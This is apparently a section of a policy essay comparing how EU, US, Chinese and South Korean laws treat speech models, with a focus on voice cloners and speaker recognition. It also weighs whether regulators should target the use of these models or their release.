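The Act regulates some models directly. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, must document the models, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. In July 2025, the European Commission announced guidance on who has these duties (*Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

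Under the guidance's initial test, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, presents this as a firm rule. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the test is only indicative, since a model can pass it but be too narrow to qualify, or fail it and still qualify because it is broadly capable.

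The European Commission uses a speech recognition model as an example of one that meets the computing and output criteria for general-purpose AI but is too narrow to qualify. In a passage quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the model exceeds the computing threshold and generates text, but "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks (transcribing speech)".

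A synthesiser that only reads text aloud should escape for the same reason. There is some doubt, because Freshfields reports that the Commission regards the ability to generate text or speech as a strong sign of generality. Most synthesisers are also too small to reach the threshold. A common estimate is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. For a model the size of Voxtral TTS's backbone, which has 3.4 billion parameters and handles 12.5 frames of sound a second, the amount of audio needed to reach 10²³ is

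10²³ / (6 × 3.4 × 10⁹ × 12.5 × 3,600) ≈ 109 million hours,

or more than 40 times what Kyutai used for its main synthesiser. The estimate counts each frame as one token and leaves out any earlier training on text, which could push a synthesiser built from an existing language model over the threshold.

Computing power is a reasonable sign that a model can do many things, but a voice cloner is hazardous because it is good at a single task. Classifying it as general-purpose would not make it much safer, since the required documentation and copyright policy don't stop anyone from copying a stranger's voice.

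A developer's legal duties depend on how it packages its speech models. Suppose a company trains a transcriber, a voice cloner and a large model that listens, talks and answers questions. The combined model is general-purpose, but the transcriber is not, and the cloner probably isn't either. A company that publishes the first two separately therefore has fewer duties than one that publishes the third, although the separate cloner is just as useful for fraud. A customer who builds a product on any of these models also takes on duties, which depend on what the product does. Someone who uses the combined model to identify speakers in a crowd has built a high-risk system, even if the developer never intended that use.

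### When American law makes a toolmaker liable

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its rules on voices come from several separate laws. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* says this made such voices illegal in robocalls, but they remain legal if the recipient has agreed to the call. The ruling applies to whoever makes the calls and treats preset and cloned voices the same. It creates no duties for the company that made the model.

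Tennessee went further with its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, which protects a person's voice from unauthorised imitation. It also lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. A service that sells a singer's voice without her agreement clearly qualifies. A general voice-cloning tool is harder to classify, because it works the same way whether or not the speaker has consented. A court would have to decide whether a tool's "function" means what it was built for or what most people do with it.

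A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would settle that question mostly in developers' favour. Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. The latest action listed by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 is from 24 June, when the bill joined those awaiting a vote in the full Senate.

The text in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Someone who distributes a tool would be liable only if it meets one of three conditions:

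- its main design purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people
- it has little other commercial use
- the distributor, or a partner acting with the distributor's knowledge, promotes it for that purpose

To be liable, the distributor must also know that the tool meets one of the conditions, or deliberately avoid finding out. If the tool meets none of them, the distributor is not liable for replicas that the tool's users publish.

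Under this test, Alibaba could publish Qwen's cloner at little legal risk, because it copies any voice a user supplies and isn't designed around particular people. Someone who fine-tuned it to imitate one famous singer and shared the result would be at much greater risk. Kyutai's Pocket TTS would probably be at little risk too, but the maker of the *Hogwarts Legacy* mod could be liable if the actors hadn't consented.

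The bill would help performers more than victims of fraud. It covers replicas made available to the public, which probably excludes a scam call to one parent. It would have helped the voice actors who signed away their voices before they could know what that meant, because a licence granted during a person's lifetime could last at most ten years and would need a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. News reports, documentaries and satire would be exempt in most circumstances. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, the bill would also block future state laws on digital replicas, which suggests that Tennessee's existing law would survive.

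The strictest American law on recognition is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a private company to get a person's written agreement before collecting a "voiceprint", and people can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. In 2024 the state limited each person to one payment, however many times the company had collected the same data in the same way. Courts have generally not treated an ordinary recording as a voiceprint, so the law usually doesn't cover plain transcription. State and local government agencies are exempt.

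Illinois's law can also make it harder to prevent misuse of voice cloning. To check that a consent recording and a voice sample come from the same person, a service may need to make a voiceprint of each. A fraudster who uploads somebody else's voice cannot supply that person's written agreement, so the service risks a lawsuit for running the check that would catch him. A company could reasonably respond by not offering cloning in Illinois or by dropping the check. Dropping the check would leave people less protected.

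### China and South Korea

China regulates synthesis much earlier in the process. Since January 2023, services that edit faces or voices have had to verify users' identities and tell users to get separate consent from anyone whose face or voice they alter. Companies that supply models or other tools for generating or editing faces and voices must carry out a security assessment. Rules in force since September 2025 also require synthetic content to carry both labels that people can notice and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

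China's security assessment comes closer to a duty at release than the AI Act's labelling rules do. But it didn't stop Alibaba from releasing Qwen's voice cloner for anyone to download in January 2026. Once the weights are on a computer abroad, the Chinese rules on consent and identity no longer protect anyone whose voice might be imitated.

China's rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. Companies may use it only when they have a specific purpose and need it for that purpose. They must offer another way to prove identity if one would work, and must register with the authorities once they store data on 100,000 faces. The rules don't apply to research or to training algorithms, so they restrict how a shop or landlord uses face recognition but not the development of the software. They allow cameras in public places when public security requires them, which gives the state wide discretion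 and leaves people less protected from the police than from businesses.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a similar structure to the European law and also places heavier duties on some biometric analysis than on synthesis. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and disclose when realistic sound, images or video are synthetic. Analysing biometric data for criminal investigations counts as "high-impact" AI, which also requires measures such as risk management and human supervision. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing them.

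### Why most of these laws leave weights alone

| What the law attaches to | Examples | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The model | EU duties for general-purpose models, Chinese security assessments | The developer |
| The product or service | EU marking, Chinese identity checks, toolmaker rules in Tennessee and the NO FAKES bill | Whoever offers it to others |
| The use | EU bans on identification and inferring emotions, the robocall ruling, Illinois's privacy law, Chinese face-recognition rules | The police force, employer, caller or company |
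| The output | Deepfake labels in the EU and South Korea, the NO FAKES right over replicas | Whoever publishes it |

Only the first row directly concerns a developer about to publish weights, and neither of its examples requires the developer to withhold a voice cloner. Suppose a small company in Berlin wants to publish a model that copies any voice from ten seconds of audio. The model is too narrow to be general-purpose, and without an app around it, it isn't an AI system that has to mark its output. The company isn't identifying anyone or placing calls. If NO FAKES became law, the company would be safe in the United States as long as it did not advertise the model for imitating people without permission. It could publish a speaker-recognition model almost as freely, because the bans and high-risk rules would apply to whoever built a surveillance system with it.

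The most likely exception is the new European ban on sexual material, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers audio as well as images. Providers may not market a system intended to make such material. They also may not market one that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, unless it has reasonable safeguards. An unrestricted voice-cloning app will read any script in any voice, so companies could not sell one in Europe if a court decided that a cloned voice reading a sexual script showed a real person "engaged in sexually explicit activities".

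It is less clear whether the ban covers model weights released on their own. Like the labelling duties, the ban applies to systems. But in explaining it, the European Union suggests data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards, and both change the model itself. It also expects corrective measures to reflect how the provider distributes a system, and mentions open-source releases. Lawmakers were therefore thinking about published models, but they didn't settle what a developer must do once it no longer controls the copies.

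### Regulating use or regulating release

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, wants governments to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. In a 2024 dispute over a Californian safety bill, he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then at Princeton University, made the related argument in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model writing a persuasive email lacks the information needed to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. Similarly, a voice cloner receives only a recording, whether the sample comes from a consenting patient or a stranger's video.

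People who favour duties at release think this relies too heavily on the police. The 2024 open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, whose signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called for developers and distributors to prevent their audio and visual products from creating harmful deepfakes, and to be held liable if their safeguards were too easy to get around. Fraud is already illegal almost everywhere, and a law against using a cloned voice for it adds little if nobody can find the caller. A developer is easier to find, can test its product before release and decides whether it has safeguards.

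Supporters of regulating use reply that a release rule restrains only the developers who obey it. If a company in one country withholds its voice-cloning model, people there can download another from abroad, and good models are already on many computers. The rule would also take a useful tool away from patients and dubbing studios because of what other people might do. Supporters of release duties can answer that many product-safety laws also reduce harm without stopping every determined criminal, and that punishing misuse afterward can't recall a published file.

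For recognition, the case for regulating use seems stronger. Employers, shops and police forces are easy to identify, and inspectors can ask to see their systems. A deaf student and an employer who records staff can use the same transcriber, so a rule against releasing it would deny it to both. Regulating use fails when the state is the user and has exempted itself, as Illinois does for its agencies and the EU does for national security. But withholding a recogniser would not stop a government that can build or buy its own.

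The case for imposing duties on providers of voice-cloning services is stronger than Ng's comparison with electric motors suggests. A motor's maker can't check who will use it, but a hosted service can check for consent by asking the speaker to read a new phrase. A legislature could adapt the EU's new ban by prohibiting the sale of any system that copies a voice from a sample without reasonably verifying the speaker's consent. Most of the six companies Consumer Reports tested would have violated such a rule, but it would not affect preset voices or transcription.

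The same rule would effectively ban the publication of open-weight voice cloners, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the check. Lawmakers who want such a ban should state it explicitly and show that the cloner in question adds something to what people can already download. Very few voice cloners released in late 2026 would meet that condition.
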